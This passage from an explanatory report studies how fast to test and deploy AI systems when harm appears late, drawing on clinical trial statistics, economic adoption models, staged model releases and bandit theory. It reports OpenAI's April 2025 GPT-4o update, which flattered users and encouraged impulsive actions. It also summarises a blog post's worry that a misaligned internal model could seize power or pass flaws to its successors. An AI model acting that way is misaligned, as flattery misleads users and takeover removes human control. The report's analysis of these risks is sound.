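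Chick and colleagues find all three regions in an illustration with invented numbers, where the delay is 1,000 pairs and the maximum is 2,000. When they halve the delay, the fixed-size region disappears. A trial that stops in stage I then has fewer outcomes still to come, so going on to stage II is more attractive. The five-month pilot in the running example is a fixed-size trial because it ends before any result arrives.

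### What the best design gained for stents

Chick and colleagues apply the model to the SIRIUS trial of stents, small tubes that hold a narrowed artery open. The trial randomised 1,058 patients to drug-coated or bare metal stents and followed them for a year. Recruitment took about seven months, so no one-year outcome was available in time to shorten it.

They assume that 2 million future patients would be affected, that each pair in the trial costs $200 and that a year of life in full health is worth $50,000. The initial estimate has the same weight as results from 20 pairs, later benefits are discounted by 1 per cent a year, and a trial may enrol at most 2,000 pairs. They compare the best sequential plan with one that always enrols 529 pairs, as SIRIUS did, and one that uses the initial estimate to choose the best number of pairs in advance.

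When the initial estimate was near zero, the sequential plan was worth about $20 million more than the 529-pair trial and $10 million more than the best fixed-size trial. In simulations, wherever a sequential trial was the best choice, the plan led to the better treatment at least 96 per cent of the time. Outcomes that arrived after the end of recruitment reversed the decision in at most 3 per cent of cases.

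Where the sequential plan's advantage was greatest, it enrolled about as many patients as the other plans or more, so the advantage did not come from testing less. Very small trials were never best, because even a small trial postpones the decision by at least a year.

The $20 million that the best sequential plan adds is less than 1 per cent of the value of the 529-pair trial, which is about $2.99 billion by the model's formulas. Under the same assumptions and with an initial estimate of exactly zero, choosing without a trial is worth nothing on average. As in Heydari's model of practice and skill, a simple plan made in advance gains nearly all the value, provided that it includes the investment in learning.

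A second application, to hip surgery, has the same one-year lag but recruits only 23 pairs a year. The sequential plan was worth about £6 million more than either alternative, or about £44 for each of 135,000 future patients, compared with $5 to $10 each for stents. Slower recruitment means fewer pairs are awaiting outcomes at any time, which leaves more room to adjust. In the stent case, however, the sequential plan was worth more in total when recruitment was faster, so this does not make slow recruitment desirable.

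The full calculation is harder when σ² is unknown, so Chick and colleagues also tried a rule that looks only one batch of patients ahead. Recruitment continues if recruiting a batch of some size and then waiting for all outcomes is worth more than stopping now. In the stent case, the rule performed much like an approximation to the full calculation. It avoids the worst error of the one-step rule because the batch can be large enough to change the decision.

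### Why delay removes the advantage of stopping early

In most large trials, statisticians do not reanalyse the results after every patient. In a group sequential trial, they analyse the results at a few planned points and stop the trial if the evidence crosses a boundary. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, a 1978 paper, pointed out that more patients enter while doctors wait to see whether tumours respond. If those patients complete their treatment, their results may weaken the finding that stopped the trial. According to the paper, this should not be a serious problem unless the delay is unduly long.

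*Group sequential tests for delayed responses* (Hampson and Jennison, 2013) gives an example based on a cholesterol trial with a four-week outcome. The test statistic reaches 2.4 at the first analysis and crosses the boundary of 2.3. Recruitment stops, the 16 outstanding results arrive, and the statistic falls to 2.1. Under the usual rules, it is unclear whether the trial has succeeded.

Statisticians handle late outcomes by separating the decision to stop recruiting from the decision about the treatment. At each interim analysis, recruitment stops if the test statistic is above an upper boundary or below a lower one. The statisticians then wait for the outcomes of patients already recruited, recalculate the statistic and compare it with a third value, which alone determines whether they declare the treatment effective. They set all these values in advance to keep the chance of wrongly declaring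 the treatment effective at a chosen level, such as 2.5 per cent. The third value can be lower than the upper boundary, so they can still declare the treatment effective if the statistic falls slightly after recruitment stops.

This resolves the ambiguity, but it does not reduce the number of patients who entered during the wait. Hampson and Jennison measure the delay as a share of the time needed to recruit the maximum number of patients. With immediate outcomes, a trial with three analyses needs on average 29.6 per cent fewer patients than one of fixed size. A delay of 10 per cent reduces this saving to 22.3 per cent, and a delay of 25 per cent removes about half of the original saving.

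There are two reasons for the loss. First, even if the trial stops at the first analysis, a large part of the maximum number of patients has already enrolled. Second, patients whose results are still pending add to the size of the trial but little to its accuracy, because their results seldom change the decision. In the cholesterol example, the chance that they reverse it is never above about 1 per cent.

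The pilot in the running example shows the same effect. The table compares the best fixed-length pilot with the best pilot that stops at the first sign of harm, for three lags.

| Lag in months | Fixed length | Early stopping allowed | Gain from early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.53 | 13.06 | 1.53 |
| 3 | 10.08 | 10.86 | 0.78 |
| 6 | 8.04 | 8.04 | 0 |

If results lagged by six months, the organisation could extend the pilot until they arrived, but the losses from the extra months would outweigh the benefit of being able to stop early.

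Mukherjee, Grayling and Wason (2023) examined standard group sequential designs in *Evaluating the impact of outcome delay*. These designs make no special provision for the pipeline, the patients already recruited whose outcomes are not yet known. They also found that at least half of the expected saving in patients disappears once the delay exceeds a quarter of the recruitment period. For a trial that recruits steadily over 24 months, a two-month delay removes from 21 per cent of the saving with two analyses to 34 per cent with five. If recruitment speeds up throughout the trial, the losses are 31 and 47 per cent. In the worst case, the loss was 215 per cent, so the sequential trial needed more patients than a trial of fixed size.

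Mukherjee and colleagues examined a schizophrenia trial that planned to recruit 220 people in seven months and measure the outcome after 24 weeks. The trial's registration does not give the full design, so they reconstructed one with three analyses. All 220 people would have enrolled by the time the first 74 had outcomes, so stopping the trial then would not have reduced enrollment. An ordinary trial with a single final analysis would have needed only 214 people. When delays are long, holding the first analysis later reduces this inefficiency.

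Sequential trials still save time when outcomes arrive late. In an example that Hampson and Jennison modelled on a stroke trial, a fixed-size trial takes 484 days with a 120-day delay, and the best sequential design takes 360 days on average, a saving of 124 days. With immediate outcomes, the saving is 123 days. Someone testing an AI system with slow outcomes can therefore expect interim analyses to lead to an earlier decision, but may not expose far fewer people.

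An early measurement can recover part of the loss. Hampson and Jennison consider a ten-year study of bone fractures within five years of treatment, in which doctors also measure bone density after one year. Without the early measurement, the sequential design needs 93.5 per cent as many patients as a fixed one. With it, the figure falls to 90.4 per cent if bone density has a correlation of −0.7 with fractures, and to 85.9 per cent if the correlation is −0.9. Bone density is a proxy indicator that affects only when recruitment stops, and the final decision is based on fractures.

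The special designs are probably not worth their complexity. Schüürhuis, Wassmer and colleagues (2024), in *Two-stage group-sequential designs with delayed responses*, compared them with standard designs and found limited gains, which depended heavily on the timing of the interim analysis and the number of patients in the pipeline. They conclude that the differences are marginal overall and that the choice can rest on practical feasibility. Hampson and Jennison's own figures also show little gain when delays are short. When the delay is 10 per cent of the recruitment period, taking account of the pipeline lowers the average trial size from 78.2 to 77.7 per cent of that of a fixed trial. When the delay is 40 per cent, the reduction is larger, from 99.2 to 91.5 per cent, but most of the benefit of stopping early has already been lost. An organisation without trial statisticians would lose little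 by choosing a sensible trial length in advance and waiting for all the results.

### What carries over to AI systems

The theory applies best to systems that handle separate cases whose outcomes someone eventually records. Mammogram reading is a good example, because hospitals can count the women whose outcomes are still unknown. A hospital can also decide before a trial starts how late results will affect the approval. It should be willing to test more when more people will be affected, since in the model a larger *P* makes it worthwhile to continue testing over a wider range of estimates.

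Clinical trials also assume that the treatment, such as a stent, stays the same while doctors wait for results, but AI systems often change. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company made five major updates in about a year to GPT-4o, then the main model in its chatbot ChatGPT. With a six-month lag, results would be for a model two or three updates old. They would still be useful if the old and new versions behaved alike in the relevant respect. One could include them in the initial estimate, counting a hundred old cases as, say, ten new ones. The theory does not determine how much weight old cases should get, and the right weight could be zero if an update changes the behaviour in question.

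A further assumption is that outcomes are independent given *W*. This can fail because copies of one model share its faults, and doctors in one hospital share training and habits. By a standard formula from survey statistics, *m* cases with pairwise correlation ρ give as much information as *m*/(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent cases. With a correlation of 0.05, a thousand cases from one hospital give as much information as about 20 independent ones. More cases from that hospital would add little, so it is better to add hospitals.

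The pipeline is also more dangerous when errors are dependent. Late results in the stent simulations rarely reversed a decision, partly because independent errors tend to cancel out. But if a change in an AI system's surroundings triggers a fault that affects every later case, the outcomes in the pipeline can all be bad. The 3 per cent reversal figure therefore does not apply to AI systems without separate evidence about how their errors are related.

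The most serious gap concerns slow harm. The model assumes that the trial measures the right outcome after a known, fixed time. *Optimal sequential sampling with delayed observations and unknown variance* (Chick, Forster and Pertile, 2015) lists the fixed delay as a limitation. A three-month trial at the radiation clinic would have ended before the loss of skill became clear. Enrolling ten times as many clinicians for the same three months would have given a more precise estimate of the speed gain but no information about later months.

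Some differences make AI easier to test. Testers can often pause a test and resume it, which both clinical models rule out, and they can sometimes replay old cases whose outcomes are already known. Replaying a scan from five years ago shows at once whether the system would have missed a cancer, but not how doctors' skills will change once they rely on the system.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

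On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model markedly more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company's two accounts of the episode describe what it knew when it approved the update.

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which score a model on prepared questions without exposing the public to it, generally looked good, including those of behaviour. In A/B tests, which compare the reactions of users given the new version with those of other users, the small group who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The testers had not been specifically told to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. No evaluation in the approval process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI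 had discussed the risk for some time and was researching emotional reliance.

OpenAI had favourable numbers, but a few experts were uneasy. It released the update because users had responded well, and later described that decision as "the wrong call". In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

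The same kind of feedback had also shaped the model, because the update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that was poor evidence of how the whole update would behave. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes an OpenAI model designer who pointed to another cause, the instructions given to the model at launch, so the company's explanation may not be complete.

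OpenAI watched early usage for two days after the release. By Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so even a test on 1 per cent of them would have involved five million people in its first week.

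The quick reversal suggests that a long lag was not the main reason the tests failed. Sycophancy was visible within days, and some testers had sensed a problem before launch. The A/B test failed mostly because it measured whether people liked the answers, not whether the answers were good for them. In the clinical model's terms, each new user made the estimate of the wrong quantity more precise, so a longer test with the same measure could have made the company more confident in its mistake.

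Delay may still have mattered for harms that nobody measured, such as the separation distress that built up over weeks in the experiment by Kirk and colleagues. The sycophantic update was fully available for only a few days, so its withdrawal provides little evidence of how months of use would have affected people who sought personal advice from it. OpenAI said that seeking such advice had become much more common within a year.

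OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is a proxy measurement or an expert's impression and the A/B results look good. It also planned an optional early test phase for volunteers. These changes give more weight to the kind of warning the company had overruled. In its second account, OpenAI also promised better A/B tests but set no minimum length for them.

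## Choosing how fast to expand use

After approving a system, an organisation still has to decide how widely and how soon to use it. It can release the system fully, run a small pilot, expand in steps, or wait for evidence from elsewhere. Full release exposes everyone before the first results arrive. A pilot exposes few people, but the organisation has to learn enough from it to justify the next step. Expanding in steps increases exposure as evidence comes in. Waiting exposes nobody, but it helps only if evidence appears without the organisation using the system itself.

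### Pilots in the running example

In the approval example, the organisation made one permanent decision after its pilot. Suppose instead that it can change the scale of use every month, and that it permanently stops using the system at the first sign of harm. Everything else stays the same. The pilot runs at a tenth of full scale, and a harmful system does harm in half of the months it runs, and the harm shows six months later.

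Two clean months leave the probability of harm at 0.059, just above the 0.05 limit for full use, so the organisation needs a third clean month, which lowers it to 0.030. It could run one-month pilots one at a time, starting each only after the previous result comes back clean. Three such pilots take 18 of the 24 months, or 21 if the organisation needs an extra month to react to each result. Running the pilot for three consecutive months provides the same evidence, and the last result arrives just before the choice for month 9.

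The harm figures in the table are averages for a system that is in fact harmful. The last column weighs both possibilities.

| Plan | Full use from | Harm during pilot | Harm overall | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release at once | month 1 | none | 140 | −7.4 |
| Three one-month pilots in sequence | month 19 | 3.5 | 18.5 | 1.5 |
| Three consecutive pilot months | month 9 | 6 | 23.5 | 8.6 |
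| Five consecutive pilot months | month 9 | 10 | 16.9 | 10.0 |

Of the three pilot plans, the sequence causes the least harm during testing, because the organisation will probably have stopped a harmful system before the third pilot. But it leaves only six months for full use. The five-month pilot causes the most harm during testing but the least overall, because its last two results, which arrive just after full use begins, usually reveal a harmful system that got through the first three months by luck. A decision-maker who considered only the harm during testing would choose the sequence, which causes more harm overall and has a much lower payoff than the five-month pilot.

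Benefit and harm here both grow in proportion to use, and a pilot at a tenth of full scale provides as much information as full use. The best choice in any month is therefore no use, a small pilot or full use, rather than anything in between. Expanding step by step could be justified if some uses were riskier than others, if some harms appeared only at a larger scale, or if early use could not be undone.

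The example also makes an optimistic assumption about how much a small pilot can reveal. If the chance of revealing harm fell in proportion to scale, from 0.5 to 0.05 a month, it would take 31 clean pilot months to bring the probability of harm below 0.05. The organisation would then have to test at a larger scale, and three months of full use followed by a pause would have an expected payoff of only 0.5. The more realistic assumption depends on the type of harm. Rare errors in reading scans turn up in proportion to the number of scans, so a tenth of the cases reveals about a tenth of the errors. Loss of skill depends on how long each clinician uses the tool, so a pilot with ten clinicians may reveal it almost as well as one with a hundred.

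### Learning by waiting

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that evidence arrives over time, however little people use the technology. In their model, each sector of an economy chooses between an old technology and a new one whose quality grows faster. With probability μ, there will eventually be a "disaster", meaning that the new technology turns out to have many harmful uses. If a disaster is coming, it arrives at a random time, at a rate of λ per year. As long as no disaster happens, people grow more optimistic, and μ falls at the rate λμ(1 − μ).

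When a disaster arrives, sectors using the new technology switch back to the old one if they can. Each has a probability η of being unable to switch, in which case it suffers damage from then on in proportion to the new technology's quality.

Suppose that the new technology suits all sectors equally well. Let *N* and *O* be the quality of the new and the old technology, *g*ₙ and *g*ₒ their growth rates, ρ the discount rate, and *d* a sector's damage as a multiple of its output. A sector should then adopt the new technology if

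*N* − *O* > μλη [*O*/(ρ − *g*ₒ) + (*d* − 1)*N*/(ρ − *g*ₙ)].

The left side is what the sector gains by using the new technology now. On the right, μλη is the rate at which a disaster would trap the sector. The bracket is what the sector would then lose over all future years, which is the old technology's output plus the amount by which the damage exceeds the new technology's output. As μ falls and the quality gap widens, the condition holds in more sectors, starting with those where the damage would be smallest. When the new technology's growth advantage is large enough, adoption starts slowly and speeds up once a disaster has become unlikely.

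In the numerical example, the probability of a disaster starts at 0.2, as in the running example. A disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years to arrive on average. Half of the sectors using the new technology would be stuck with it, and the damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology grows by 2 per cent a year and the discount rate is 4 per cent. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8 per cent.

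Faster growth can justify slower adoption for two reasons. A technology that improves faster also becomes more damaging if it goes wrong. And when growth nearly cancels out discounting, postponing the benefits barely reduces their value. At 3.8 per cent growth, a year's delay lowers the value of the new technology's output by only about 0.2 per cent. Adoption is slower only in the later stages, however. By the model's formula, the faster-growing technology enters its first sectors after about 9 years, compared with 18 for the slower one, because it becomes clearly better than the old technology sooner. But it takes 48 years to reach half of the sectors, compared with 35 for the slower one.

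The figures of 40 and 60 years depend on parameters that Acemoglu and Lensman chose for illustration. They took the growth rates from a consultancy's forecast and set the probability of disaster at twice a median estimate of existential risk from a survey of AI experts. They also assume that the damage grows with the technology's capability and is never smaller than the technology's output. In this model, private firms adopt the technology too fast because they bear only part of the damage, so a regulator may have reason to slow them down.

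When harm is delayed, the most important assumption is that people learn at the same pace whether or not anyone uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend it by arguing that people can gradually recognise possible misuses before a technology is in full use, but they concede that early adoption may speed up learning. Waiting alone would be useless in the running example, but a real hospital can learn by waiting if other hospitals use the technology first and publish what they find.

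### Learning by doing

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes the opposite. A planner chooses a level of adoption between 0 and 1 in each of two periods. Adoption brings a benefit *b* per unit and, with probability μ, a larger damage *d* per unit. If AI is harmful, the probability that the planner finds out before the second period equals *x*, the level of adoption in the first. The planner is therefore certain to discover the harm after full adoption but cannot discover it without any adoption.

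Suppose first that the planner can reverse adoption. If they adopt fully at once and continue only if no harm appears, they expect

*b* − μ*d* + δ(1 − μ)*b*,

where δ is the discount factor. This is positive if μ is below (1 + δ)*b*/(*d* + δ*b*). (Gans's draft has a minus sign in the denominator, which does not follow from this payoff.) Without learning, the threshold would be *b*/*d*. With the running example's benefit of 1 and harm of 20, and no discounting, learning raises the threshold from 0.05 to 0.095. Planners whose belief lies between those two values expect to lose in the first period and should adopt anyway, to find out.

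If adoption is irreversible, the level in the second period cannot fall below that in the first. The expected payoff is then

(*x* + δ)(*b* − μ*d*) + δμ(*d* − *b*)*x*(1 − *x*),

provided that silence would persuade the planner to adopt fully in the second period. The last term is the value of learning. Its factor *x*(1 − *x*) is zero without adoption, because nobody learns anything, and also zero with full adoption, because nobody is left to spare. It is largest when half of the possible users have adopted, so irreversibility supplies one of the missing reasons for gradual expansion.

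With the same numbers, full adoption in the first period is best under this payoff only if μ is below about 0.026. At 0.05 the best level is one half, and above about 0.06 it is zero. These values are calculated directly from the payoff because the draft's formula for partial adoption contains another error. The prospect of learning makes an optimistic planner more careful and leads a slightly pessimistic one to start on a limited scale. It encourages a pessimist to adopt over a much narrower range of μ than when adoption is reversible.

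Gans also puts Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption into this framework and calls it "lab learning". If adoption is reversible, learning that happens without use gives the planner no reason to hold back in the first period. The planner adopts if the expected benefit exceeds the expected damage, and reconsiders later. The case for slow adoption therefore depends on evidence arriving without use and on early use being hard to undo. If only one of these conditions holds, the case is weaker or disappears.

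In Gans's view, testing before release works well when a product behaves the same way in the laboratory as in the world, as with drugs or building materials. It works less well when people change their behaviour in response to AI. For example, a new social media algorithm could look harmless at first but have broader effects once many people use it. Such effects are a reason to learn from real use, but they also tend to appear late, and Gans's model does not account for that delay.

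### A long lag and the case for speed

In Gans's model, any warning arrives before the planner chooses again. The original form of the running example, in which one month of use settles whether the system is harmful, shows how much depends on this timing. The table gives the highest probability of harm at which it is worth starting, for two courses of action during the wait.

| Lag in months | Full use while waiting | One month's use, then a pause |
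|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 6 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 0.095 | 0.41 |
| 18 | 0.066 | 0.27 |

If harm takes 12 months to appear and the organisation keeps the AI in full use while waiting, the example is the same as Gans's reversible case with two equal periods and no discounting, and the threshold is again 0.095. A longer lag lowers the threshold towards 0.05, its value without any learning. An organisation that pauses use after the first month can justify starting at much higher probabilities of harm, even with a lag of 18 months.

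A long lag therefore undermines the case for expanding quickly but leaves the case for starting early largely intact. Gans's first period covers both the experiment and the wait for its result. When the wait is long, most use during it adds to any harm that has yet to appear, without producing evidence in time to guide expansion. If harm is easier to detect with more users, it may be right to start with a large test, but it should be short. Where harm requires long exposure, as with loss of skill, it is better for a small group to keep using the system while everyone else waits.

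When harm appears late, adoption that was reversible at first can also become irreversible. For example, a hospital's staff may lose their manual skills before anyone notices. According to Gans's analysis, learning is then a much weaker reason to adopt quickly.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the planner becomes more optimistic with each year that passes without observed harm, starting with the first. But if a harmful use took five years to show its effects, the first five years would provide no evidence about whether it was safe, and the optimism that justifies expansion should start five years later.

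### Three release models from 2026

Three 2026 papers are about when to make a single decision. None includes a possible harm that people discover only after use, so they add reasons for staging a release that don't depend on delayed feedback about harm.

Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, considers a firm that can deploy an AI system now, run a pilot, or wait. After a pilot or a wait, it sees how good AI has become and then decides whether to deploy. Immediate deployment earns money at once, but the installed system captures only part of later improvements in AI. A pilot earns nothing and builds skills that the firm can use later. It is at least as good as waiting if its cost, *p*, satisfies

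*p* ≤ δE[max((*k* + *l*)*M* − *I*, 0) − max(*kM* − *I*, 0)].

Here *k* is the firm's present skill, *l* is the skill that a pilot adds, *M* is the later quality of AI, and *I* is the cost of deployment. The first maximum is the later payoff with the skill gained from the pilot, and the second is the later payoff without it.

In the baseline, *k* is 0.8, *l* is 0.4, *I* is 2, *p* is 0.12, the discount factor is 0.95 and the present quality of AI is 1. Suppose the firm expects quality to rise to 1.8. If an installed system gains a fifth of the improvement, the pilot is worth 0.117, waiting 0.014 and immediate deployment −0.098. If it gains four fifths, immediate deployment is best, at 0.358. If the firm expects quality to rise to 2.4 and the system gains a fifth of the improvement, the pilot's lead over immediate deployment grows, with the pilot worth 0.726 and deployment 0.016. Faster progress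 can favour holding back, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, but here the reason is that today's system will soon be out of date.

Tewari, who works at an investment firm focused on AI, notes that all these values are illustrative. The model leaves out harm, which favours immediate deployment. Where immediate deployment is best, it leads the pilot by 0.241 and earns 0.8 in its first period, so a hidden expected harm equal to a third of those earnings would put the pilot ahead. The model also treats the skills gained from a pilot as certain, whereas a pilot in the running example is valuable because its outcome is uncertain.

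The other two papers are about AI models that both attackers and defenders of computer systems could use. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a developer's decision about how long to give defenders a new AI model before everyone else gets it. Attackers need to find a flaw and write code that exploits it. Defenders need to find the flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users take time to install. This longer process puts defenders at a disadvantage when both sides get a better model at the same time.

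The paper gives weekly probabilities of success for attackers' and defenders' tasks in the step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview, both made by the AI company Anthropic. These probabilities imply that an attacker with Mythos needs about 7 weeks on average to exploit a single flaw, while a defender with Mythos needs about 10 weeks to ship a patch. An attacker who still has Opus 4.6 needs nearly 12 weeks. Giving defenders Mythos first therefore lets a typical defender ship a patch before a typical attacker exploits the flaw, although complete installation takes another 9 weeks.

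In the calibrated game with two flaws, the best head start for defenders is 24 weeks. Compared with immediate public release, it raises their welfare by 3.48, where 1 is the damage from one week's attack on a flaw that nobody has patched, and lowers the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27. Giving both sides better models helps the defenders little. Moving both from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raises the defenders' welfare only from −13.79 to −13.22 and makes attacks more frequent.

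These numbers are less precise than they look. Only the speed at which users install patches comes from measured data, which show an average of 63 days to fix a flaw. Landolt and colleagues got the success probabilities by asking a language model, GPT-5.1, to play five security experts and estimate them from benchmark results. They looked for the range of delay penalties in which the best head start is neither zero nor as long as possible, then set the penalty at 0.05 per week. When they varied GPT-5.1's probabilities in a game with one flaw, some head start was best in 95 per cent of draws for this release, but its median length was 12 weeks, half the headline figure. The game therefore supports giving defenders a head start more strongly than it supports any particular length.

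It also assumes that attackers cannot get an equivalent model during the head start. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) drops that assumption and compares four policies for a model whose weights a developer could publish. The developer can keep control of access, give selected defenders a head start before publishing, publish at once with safeguards, or publish at once with minimal restrictions. Sophisticated attackers look for substitutes, for example by theft or from foreign developers. If attackers find substitutes faster than most defenders do, withholding the model delays defenders more than attackers.

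A head start works only if defenders have their protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at a rate μ, attackers find substitutes at a rate λ and the head start lasts τ years, the probability of this is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

Commey's baseline has μ = 2.5 and λ = 0.95 per year, so defenders take about five months on average to get ready, and attackers take just over a year to find a substitute. At those rates, the 168-day head start from Landolt and colleagues' game would succeed with a probability of about 0.58. An unlimited head start would raise the probability only to 0.72, because some attackers find a substitute before defenders are ready.

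In the baseline, a head start of 1.72 years gives the highest welfare (−1.067), followed by immediate publication with safeguards (−1.112), controlled access (−1.459) and publication with minimal restrictions (−1.955). The first two are nearly tied, and Commey warns against reading the 1.72 years as a recommendation because it is close to the model's two-year maximum. All the inputs to welfare are illustrative.

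Across 2,048 combinations of inputs, publication with safeguards was best in 43.6 per cent, a head start in 31.3 per cent, controlled access in 18.3 per cent and minimal restrictions in 6.8 per cent. These shares depend on how widely the inputs range and are not probabilities. Controlled access, for example, was best in 7.7 per cent of cases with narrow ranges and 32.3 per cent with wide ones. The analysis is more useful for identifying what to measure before withholding a model, above all how soon each group could get a substitute and how fast defenders turn access into protection.

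### The limited release of Claude Mythos

In early 2026, Anthropic had to decide how fast to expand use of Claude Mythos Preview. Its *System Card* (2026) describes a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. Anthropic was concerned enough to hold a 24-hour alignment review, its first of this kind, before staff could use an early version widely. Internal use began on 24 February. On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would give the model to selected partners for defensive security work instead of making it generally available. Its safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require this restriction.

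The partner programme, Project Glasswing, began with about 50 organisations, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. In June, Anthropic announced it was adding about 150 more in over 15 countries. Mozilla used the model to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser, which Landolt and colleagues put at roughly ten times the number found with Opus 4.6. At least one defender therefore used the time well, but estimating how many attacks the head start prevented would require knowing what attackers would have done with the same model.

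Anthropic also used the delay to work on safeguards. The software developer Simon Willison quotes an April statement in which the company said it planned to launch new safeguards with a less dangerous Opus model first and improve them there. This pilot lowers the stakes by using a weaker system rather than by limiting the number of users. Willison considered the security risks credible and the extra time for defenders a reasonable trade-off.

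On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a successor. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with safeguards. When separate AI systems detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic expected this to happen in less than 5 per cent of sessions and admitted the safeguards would block some harmless requests. Only approved partners received Claude Mythos 5, which is the same model with some safeguards lifted. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that OpenAI had a similar arrangement for its models with strong cyber abilities.

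The public release came nine weeks after the April announcement, much sooner than the 24 weeks in Landolt and colleagues' game. But the two are hard to compare, because the game has no public version with the dangerous abilities filtered out. If the filters hold, defenders keep their head start in cybersecurity while everyone gets the other benefits. By launch, outside testers had found no way past all of them in tests that included a bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours. However, the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards finding one in a short trial.

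Seven months after the first announcement, Anthropic had widened access to the unfiltered model but had not opened it to everyone. It had suspended access to both models and later restored it. In August it made Mythos 5 available through its security product, Claude Security (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*). It also launched a $35 million fund for securing open-source software. The latest version, Mythos 5.2, came out on 9 November 2026 with a public counterpart, Fable 5.2. TrustList's software directory entry, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, describes Mythos 5.2 as open to security and life sciences organisations that apply and are approved.

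### The gap between internal and public systems

Anthropic's staff used Mythos while the public had no access to it. The blog post *Beware delaying public deployment*, written about four months after internal use began, argues that this gap is dangerous. Its author worries that an AI system could seize power, either for its own ends or for a small group of people. The takeover might happen after a public release, but the damage would begin earlier, when the developer uses a misaligned system to build its successor. Delaying public release does not prevent that step. It also leaves outsiders less time to understand what AI can do, gives the developer an advantage over everyone else, and keeps the best models from independent safety researchers. The author tentatively recommends delaying public release only if the developer also slows down development and internal use.

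The author considers several objections. Delaying public release probably reduces misuse in the short term, for instance by people planning cyberattacks or biological weapons. The author thinks the longer-term effect is unclear, because many kinds of defenders also benefit from access, and considers current Mythos-level models unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Public release also lets competitors use the model in their own AI research, which the author calls plausibly the biggest downside. Finally, delaying public release could be a first step towards delaying internal use. A reader replied that the argument supports slowing development and internal use, and that the risk of a takeover from internal systems is probably much greater.

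Whether delay helps therefore depends on whose use causes the harm. Anthropic's restriction limited public access, and so limited outsiders' opportunity to use the model for cyberattacks. But internal use continued throughout, and through it a model might pass flaws on to its successors. A developer that counts only public users would miss this risk. The review before internal use lasted a day, and such flaws might appear only in a later model. Some problems appeared sooner, and Anthropic reports finding weaknesses in its own safety processes after staff had used Mythos Preview.

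If a model can nearly or fully automate AI research, the post's author would have companies reverse the usual order and release it publicly before using it for that research. Companies would then get their first experience with the model from lower-stakes uses. This makes sense if most public uses are less dangerous than automated research. It is harder to defend if the model can break into computer systems, and harder still if the developer publishes the weights, because it cannot take them back.

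## Choosing repeatedly among versions when results come late

A developer often has several versions of a system, such as an old model, a new one and a new one with stricter safeguards, and must repeatedly choose which to serve. Computer scientists and statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown odds. In each of *T* rounds, a learner picks one of *K* options and sees only that option's result. A round can be a month, as in the running example, or a single conversation.

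Researchers score a learner by its regret, which is what it loses compared with choosing the best version every time. If version *i* is worse than the best by Δᵢ per round and the learner picks it *N*ᵢ times, the regret is the sum of Δᵢ*N*ᵢ over all versions. A learner succeeds if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, *T*, because its average regret per round then shrinks towards zero.

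The running example is a small bandit problem with two options, using the system and leaving it idle. Expected regret, the expected shortfall against someone who knew the truth from the start, is 7.8 for the one-month trial, 19.2 for the one-step rule and 22.8 for the visible-harm rule.

### How a greedy choice locks in a bad version

A greedy learner always picks the version with the best average so far. Suppose that one version succeeds 90 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent, and that the developer tries each of them once. The good version fails and the bad one succeeds with a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The good version then has an average of 0, while the bad one's average always stays above 0, so the developer serves the bad version forever. This failure adds 0.008 per round to the expected regret, however long the developer continues. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits*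 (2021) has an example with the same probability of failure.

Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, worked out when a greedy learner can get stuck on a bad option if it knows which patterns of rewards are possible. It can get stuck when there is a "decoy", a possible but false pattern in which the bad option is the best one and its average reward is the same as in reality. A learner that believes the decoy keeps picking the bad option and never sees anything that contradicts its belief. If a decoy exists, a greedy learner that starts with one sample of each option has some chance of getting stuck for good. If none exists, the greedy learner succeeds, but so does almost any sensible method.

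The running example has a decoy, which is the false belief that a safe system is harmful. This belief makes idleness look best, and idleness yields 0 whether the system is safe or harmful, so staying idle never corrects the belief. The opposite mistake, believing that a harmful system is safe, is not a decoy, because using the system eventually reveals the harm.

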